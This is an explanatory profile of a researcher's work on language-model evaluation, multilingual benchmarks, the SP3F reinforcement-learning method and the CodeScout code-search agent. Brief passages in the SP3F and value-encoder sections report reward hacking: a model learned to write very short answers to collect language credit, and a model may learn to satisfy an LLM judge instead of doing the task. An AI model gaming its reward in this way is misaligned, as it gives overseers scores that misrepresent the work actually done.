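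Small benchmarks have wide margins of error even if everyone uses the same prompt. HumanEval has 164 problems, so by the same formula a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7.7 points. Developers often advertise small gains on such tests.

To measure the effect of a prompt, researchers have to try several. BigScience made its own version (a fork) of lm-eval that could run many prompt templates on the same dataset, and its teams used it to report the spread of scores for models such as T0 and BLOOMZ. The main library now includes this feature. But Biderman and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 version that few other researchers report the whole spread.

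### Consistent scores and valid tests

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if everyone runs it the same way. A model might do well on a medical exam but give poor advice to a patient who describes symptoms vaguely. In 2024, the team said they had designed lm-eval to give consistent measurements "regardless of (construct) validity", that is, whether or not a test measures the ability it is supposed to. They wanted to build infrastructure that could run any benchmark, and left the choice to researchers.

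This is a reasonable division of labour, since it is hard to study what a score means when each team's code produces a different one. But popular software also affects what developers aim for. The 2026 revision describes people fine-tuning models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the separators used in particular versions of lm-eval, without improving the models' underlying abilities. The revision gives validity more attention, but says it still doesn't discuss the subject in much detail.

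Sutawika and Schoelkopf went further into this in *Challenges in LM Evaluation* (2024), a two-hour tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. One of their concerns was contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Paraphrased questions are especially hard to detect. They cited a study that compared models' scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, with their scores on GSM1K, a new set in the same style. Most of the models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that developers had overfitted to the old ones.

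OLMo 1.7-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved by 24 points on MMLU. The tutorial used this to show that including instruction data in pretraining is one way to get a good score. Sutawika and Schoelkopf said this violated the assumptions behind the test, but they did not call it cheating.

Scoring rules can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score jumps from about 3% to 59%. A rule that gives credit for each digit would show smoother improvement.

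The tutorial also covered errors in the benchmarks themselves, which matter more as models approach full marks. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%. Human ratings are also imperfect, because raters differ in education, background knowledge and their ideas about good language. Sutawika and Schoelkopf repeated the paper's advice to share code and outputs but made an exception for an extra test set, which they advised keeping private. They thought this would help only a little against contamination. The research directions they listed included benchmarks that change over time and testing agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools.

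### Evaluation beyond English

Most of these examples are in English, but Sutawika has also studied whether the usual measures work in other languages. He is third of ten authors on *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization* (Forde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for which the team collected articles and summaries in English, Chinese and Indonesian. People compared the summaries in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo scores on four aspects of quality. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

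The team then checked whether automatic measures agreed with these ratings. The measures included ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, and LLM judges. The standard measures were unreliable overall, and more so in Chinese and Indonesian. This may be partly because languages form and separate words differently. In Indonesian, *membaca* and *dibaca* are both forms of the verb "read", but a simple word count treats them as unrelated. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the score can depend on how software divides the text.

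This was a small pilot study of three languages, so it can't establish which measure is best. But it is a good reason not to assume that a measure tested in English will work in other languages, especially since developers also use LLM judges to train models.

In an earlier study, *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts*, Yong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could produce realistic examples of code-mixing, the practice of combining languages within a conversation or sentence. Code-mixing is common in Southeast Asia, but there is little data for training models on it. Sutawika is ninth of 15 authors.

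The team gave 210 prompts to each of five models: ChatGPT, two versions of InstructGPT, BLOOMZ and Google's Flan-T5-XXL. Most prompts asked for English mixed with Indonesian, Malay, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Tamil, on topics such as food and traffic. Native speakers scored the mixing from 0 to 3. A sentence with no mixing scored 0, a common loanword such as "pho" scored 1, and a noun taken from the prompt's topic scored 2. Only deeper mixing scored 3 and counted as a success. One example was *pagda-drive*, which adds a Tagalog prefix to the English verb "drive".

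ChatGPT did best, particularly with Indonesian, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. It did better when the prompt defined code-mixing. When the team asked it to imagine two bilingual people talking, it often had one speak only English and the other only Vietnamese or Chinese. BLOOMZ mostly failed to mix languages, even though its training data included Indonesian, Chinese, Tamil and Vietnamese.

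The native speakers also rated how natural ChatGPT's sentences sounded, and they rated English–Tamil lowest. Some sentences had grammatical errors, and others mixed Tamil script with Tamil words in Latin letters. The food examples were repetitive, with *nasi goreng* (fried rice) in every English–Indonesian response.

ChatGPT and the newer InstructGPT model succeeded up to 96% of the time with Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. That figure can't be compared with the others because a sentence passed if it contained any Singlish expression. Some of the fluent sentences also made little sense to native speakers, including one that compared family ties to squid with chilli sauce.

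Yong and colleagues advised against using language models to generate code-mixed data without extensive human checks. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. AI researchers rated the sentences, and speakers of the same language from another region or social class might have judged them differently.

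## What does he research at Carnegie Mellon?

Sutawika's doctoral research is mostly about post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He writes on his web page that he wants to make post-training more effective for "long-horizon tasks", which take many steps.

He was probably at Carnegie Mellon by October 2024, when Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) released *Pangea*, an open model that answers questions about images in 39 languages. Sutawika is eighth of the ten authors, all from Carnegie Mellon. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of NeuLab, Graham Neubig's research group. Neubig is also the last author, usually the senior researcher, on Pangea and the three papers described below, so he is probably Sutawika's supervisor. Sutawika's latest known paper is CodeScout, from March 2026, and there is no sign that he has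 changed jobs since.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Scaling laws like those BigScience used for BLOOM predict a model's performance from its number of parameters and training tokens. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much such predictions improve with other facts about a model, such as its architecture and the mixture of text it trained on. They collected these details for 92 open pretrained models and used them to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. The extra details reduced the average error on every benchmark by a relative 3% to 28%, which can be small in absolute terms. On HumanEval, a programming test, a typical prediction was off by 8.1 points with size and tokens alone, and by 6.9 points with the other details.

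Training text with about 15–25% code seemed to give the best balance between scores on programming and language tests. Many developers don't publish what their models trained on, so the team also had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorted them by type. Models that produced more web-like text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Existing models differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons can't show what caused the differences in scores. The team also trained some small models on different mixtures, and the results mostly agreed with the comparisons. Sutawika is third of 12 authors. He shared the data collection equally with seven others and had a supporting role in the design and code.

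### Reinforcement learning and SP3F

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. With a verifiable reward, a program can check the result, for instance by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known answer. Both of Sutawika's 2026 papers use methods in which the model attempts the same question several times:

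advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

Training encourages attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. If a model gets a question wrong in all eight attempts, every reward is zero. The advantages are then zero too, so the model learns nothing from the question.

This is a common problem in low-resource languages. On MGSM, a set of simple maths word problems, Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B got 40.6% right in English but 0.8% in Swahili. At that rate, a group of eight attempts in Swahili would include a correct one at most about 6% of the time.

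Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) tackled this in *Gained In Translation* with a two-stage method, SP3F (Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback). Like the BLOOMZ project, it uses plentiful English material to improve a model in other languages. Sutawika started the project, ran all the experiments and wrote the first draft. Gokul Swamy, of the university's Robotics Institute, came up with the central idea and wrote most of the final paper.

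The first stage is fine-tuning. The team used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to translate competition maths problems with English solutions. This gave them training data in 18 languages, including Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, so they didn't need to find maths originally written in those languages. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the translated solutions. Its average accuracy across four tests rose from 14.8% to 21.7%, but its accuracy on MGSM in Swahili stayed below 1%.

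The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward with four parts:

reward = accuracy + format + language + win rate

The first three are each 0 or 1. An answer gets a point if it is correct, another if the final result is in a marked box, and a third if more than 70% of the text is in the right language. The threshold is below 100% because mathematical symbols don't belong to any language. The team first tried giving partial credit for language, but the model learned to write very short answers that scored 100%.

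The fourth part comes from an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It compares the answers two at a time and picks the one closer in meaning to the English solution, which is never shown to the model in training. Because the judge is a language model, it is subject to the Key Problem from Sutawika's evaluation work, and it may also be weak in Swahili. But since it is given the English solution, its task is closer to checking a translation than to marking maths.

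An answer's win rate is its average result against the other seven:

win rate = (result₁ + result₂ + … + result₇) / 7

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the team ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the two results. Suppose an answer has seven rivals. It beats four in both orders, loses to two in both orders, and beats the last only when it comes first. That last comparison counts as half a win, so the judge's preference for the first position cancels out. The win rate is (4 + 0.5) / 7, or about 0.64.

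Now suppose all eight answers are wrong but have the right format and language. This answer's reward is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64. Every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5, and the average reward here is 2.5. The answer's advantage is 0.14, and training makes it slightly more likely. Without the judge, every answer would have earned 2, so the model would have learned nothing.

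Win rates also help when the judge is inconsistent. It may pick answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, in which case no ranking of the three can match all its choices. Each answer has one win and one loss, so these results cancel out.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over languages. MGSM and MT Math100 test maths, Belebele tests reading, and Global MMLU Lite tests general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same model.

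| Model | Average | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.79 | 22.15 | 21.16 | 7.52 | 8.34 |
| After fine-tuning | 21.70 | 33.66 | 26.72 | 12.94 | 13.48 |
| Both stages, without the judge | 57.79 | 65.34 | 44.50 | 68.18 | 53.15 |
| Both stages, with the judge (SP3F-7B) | 61.91 | 72.50 | 56.84 | 67.54 | 50.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.87 | 66.36 | 52.12 | 56.79 | 48.20 |

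SP3F-7B beat Alibaba's version by 6 points on average with about an eighth of the post-training data (125,000 examples against a million). That comparison doesn't count the help SP3F-7B got from OpenAI's models. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and the judge compared each pair twice, which came to 56 comparisons per question and nearly 900,000 over the whole run.

The judge helped most in maths and in some of the languages with the least data. On MGSM in Telugu, accuracy rose from 14.3% without the judge to 34.1% with it. In Swahili it rose from 12.2% to 20.5%, while Alibaba's version scored 0.8%. In Indonesian it rose less, from 79.2% to 85.0%.

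Part of SP3F's lead over Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may come from formatting, because SP3F's training directly rewards putting answers in the required box. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.9% on Belebele in Hindi, although guessing among the four options would score 25%. It scored 43.8% in Hindi on MT Math100, which is harder, so its low Belebele score probably came from failing to box its answers rather than from misunderstanding the questions.

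The judge also slightly lowered the scores on the two tests outside maths. In a separate comparison, letting the judge see the English solution raised the average score only from 63.5% to 64.6%. The judge's accuracy in telling correct answers from wrong ones rose more, from 76% to 86%. The case that matters most early in training is when both final answers are wrong and only the reasoning differs. In that case, the judge picked the better reasoning 47% of the time without the solution and 60% with it, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

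A simpler method beat SP3F on two of the four tests. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first translated each question into English, it scored 60.1% on MT Math100 and 53.7% on Global MMLU Lite. But it answered in the user's language less often, 59% of the time on MT Math100, compared with 83% for SP3F-7B.

Sutawika and colleagues also tested SP3F on eight languages that were not in its training data. It averaged 58.3% accuracy on Belebele, against 39.9% for Alibaba's version. It did worse than Alibaba's version only in Gujarati, with 19.2% against 30.6%, although it did slightly better in maths in that language.

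### CodeScout

Sutawika's next project applied reinforcement learning to software. To fix a fault that a user reports, an AI agent first has to find the relevant code, which may be a few lines in a project with thousands of files. Most earlier search agents relied on special tools, such as a map of which functions call which others. Developers have to build these tools separately for each programming language.

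CodeScout has only a terminal (a text window for typing commands) and a form for submitting its answer. Sutawika shares first authorship with Aditya Bharat Soni, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Neubig is again the last of the 11 authors.

If a user reports that a program exports dates in the wrong format, CodeScout might search every file for "export" and "date", read the lines around the most promising matches, and then submit the files, modules (larger units of code, such as classes) and functions it predicts need changing. The largest version has 14 billion parameters and gets four turns, with up to five commands in each.

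The team trained the agent on bugs that programmers had already fixed, because each fix shows which code needed changing. A program can check the agent's answer against the fix without running the code, which makes training much easier to set up. They left out fixes that created or deleted files, since an agent can't be expected to guess the name of a file that doesn't exist yet.

The reward uses F1, which combines precision and recall, the two measures from the memorisation study, in a single score:

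F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a fix changed four functions and the agent names three, two of them correctly, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that named every function in the project would have perfect recall but almost no precision, so its F1 would be close to zero.

The total reward adds up the scores at three levels:

reward = F1 for files + F1 for modules + F1 for functions

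An agent that finds the right file but the wrong function therefore gets some credit. Even with this partial credit, the 14-billion-parameter model in early runs began using up all its turns without submitting anything. The team added one point for finishing in exactly four turns, which solved the problem but didn't reward finishing sooner.

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, almost never found the right code, so there was little to reward, which is the same problem SP3F was meant to solve. The team first fine-tuned it on 4,000 perfect searches by the 14-billion-parameter model, then used reinforcement learning.

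The table shows F1 scores as percentages on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. RepoNavigator is an earlier search agent with a special tool for Python.

| Model | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 43.13 | 16.08 |
| CodeScout-1.7B | 55.46 | 28.22 |
| CodeScout-4B | 68.52 | 36.78 |
| CodeScout-14B | 68.57 | 40.32 |
| RepoNavigator-32B | 67.75 | 34.09 |
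| GPT-5, with a reminder | 78.18 | 54.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a reminder | 82.01 | 61.78 |

Training more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter model's score for functions, and the model beat a version of RepoNavigator more than twice its size. It remained well behind OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both companies have since released newer models.

The reminder was a message before the last turn that told the model to submit its answer. Without it, GPT-5 scored 2.6% for functions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4%, because they usually kept searching until they ran out of turns. Those scores alone might have made CodeScout seem far better than either model.

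Results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set, were more mixed. CodeScout-14B scored 28.7% for finding functions, compared with 20.7% for RepoNavigator-32B, but RepoNavigator was better at finding files. The approach should carry over to other programming languages because it needs no special tools, but the team trained and tested it only on Python projects.

Sutawika and colleagues then tested whether better search leads to more fixes. They gave CodeScout-14B's suggestions to two other models, which tried to repair the faults in SWE-Bench Verified. For comparison, they gave the same models the correct locations, taken from the real fixes.

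| Model making the repairs | No hints | CodeScout's hints | Correct locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.4% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.2% | 46.0% | 52.0% |

With the hints, the small model fixed 86 issues instead of 67. The larger model fixed 230 instead of 226, a difference that could easily be chance, but it used about 5% less input text, so the hints may still save some money. When given the correct locations, the larger model fixed 260 issues, so a more accurate search would probably help it.

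CodeScout-14B also came to rely on just two commands, one that searches files for a pattern and one that prints chosen lines. The team suggested developers could block all other terminal commands where security matters.

### Language models as a source of rewards

In his writing, Sutawika says he finds it compelling that current language models are "effective value encoders", meaning that a model can compare answers in a way that reflects someone's preferences, or score them against a checklist. Developers could then describe in words what they want to reward, and the model would turn the description into a score. He thinks this could help with tasks where it isn't clear what counts as success, and with long tasks, where a verifiable reward may come only at the end. For example, if a programmer spends a day on a change that fails its final test, a score of zero gives no credit for the parts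 that were right.

He adds that telling a model what to value in this way may be naive. The model in training could learn to score well with the judge instead of doing the task well, much as SP3F's model learned to write short answers when language earned partial credit. To check for this, the SP3F team asked a judge without the English solutions to compare a model trained on that judge's feedback with one trained on feedback from a judge that had the solutions. It preferred the second model. This is mildly reassuring, but both judges were GPT-4o-mini and may miss the same flaws.

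SP3F only partly supports his view because its questions had definite answers and the judge could compare each attempt with a correct solution. CodeScout is closer to the long tasks he has in mind, but its rewards came entirely from checks a program could make. Neither project tested a judge on work where success is unclear.

In CodeScout, he and his co-authors wrote that coding agents could reduce demand for some routine programming and put people out of work, and they called for safeguards and human oversight. He does not discuss AI risk, alignment or regulation on his page.
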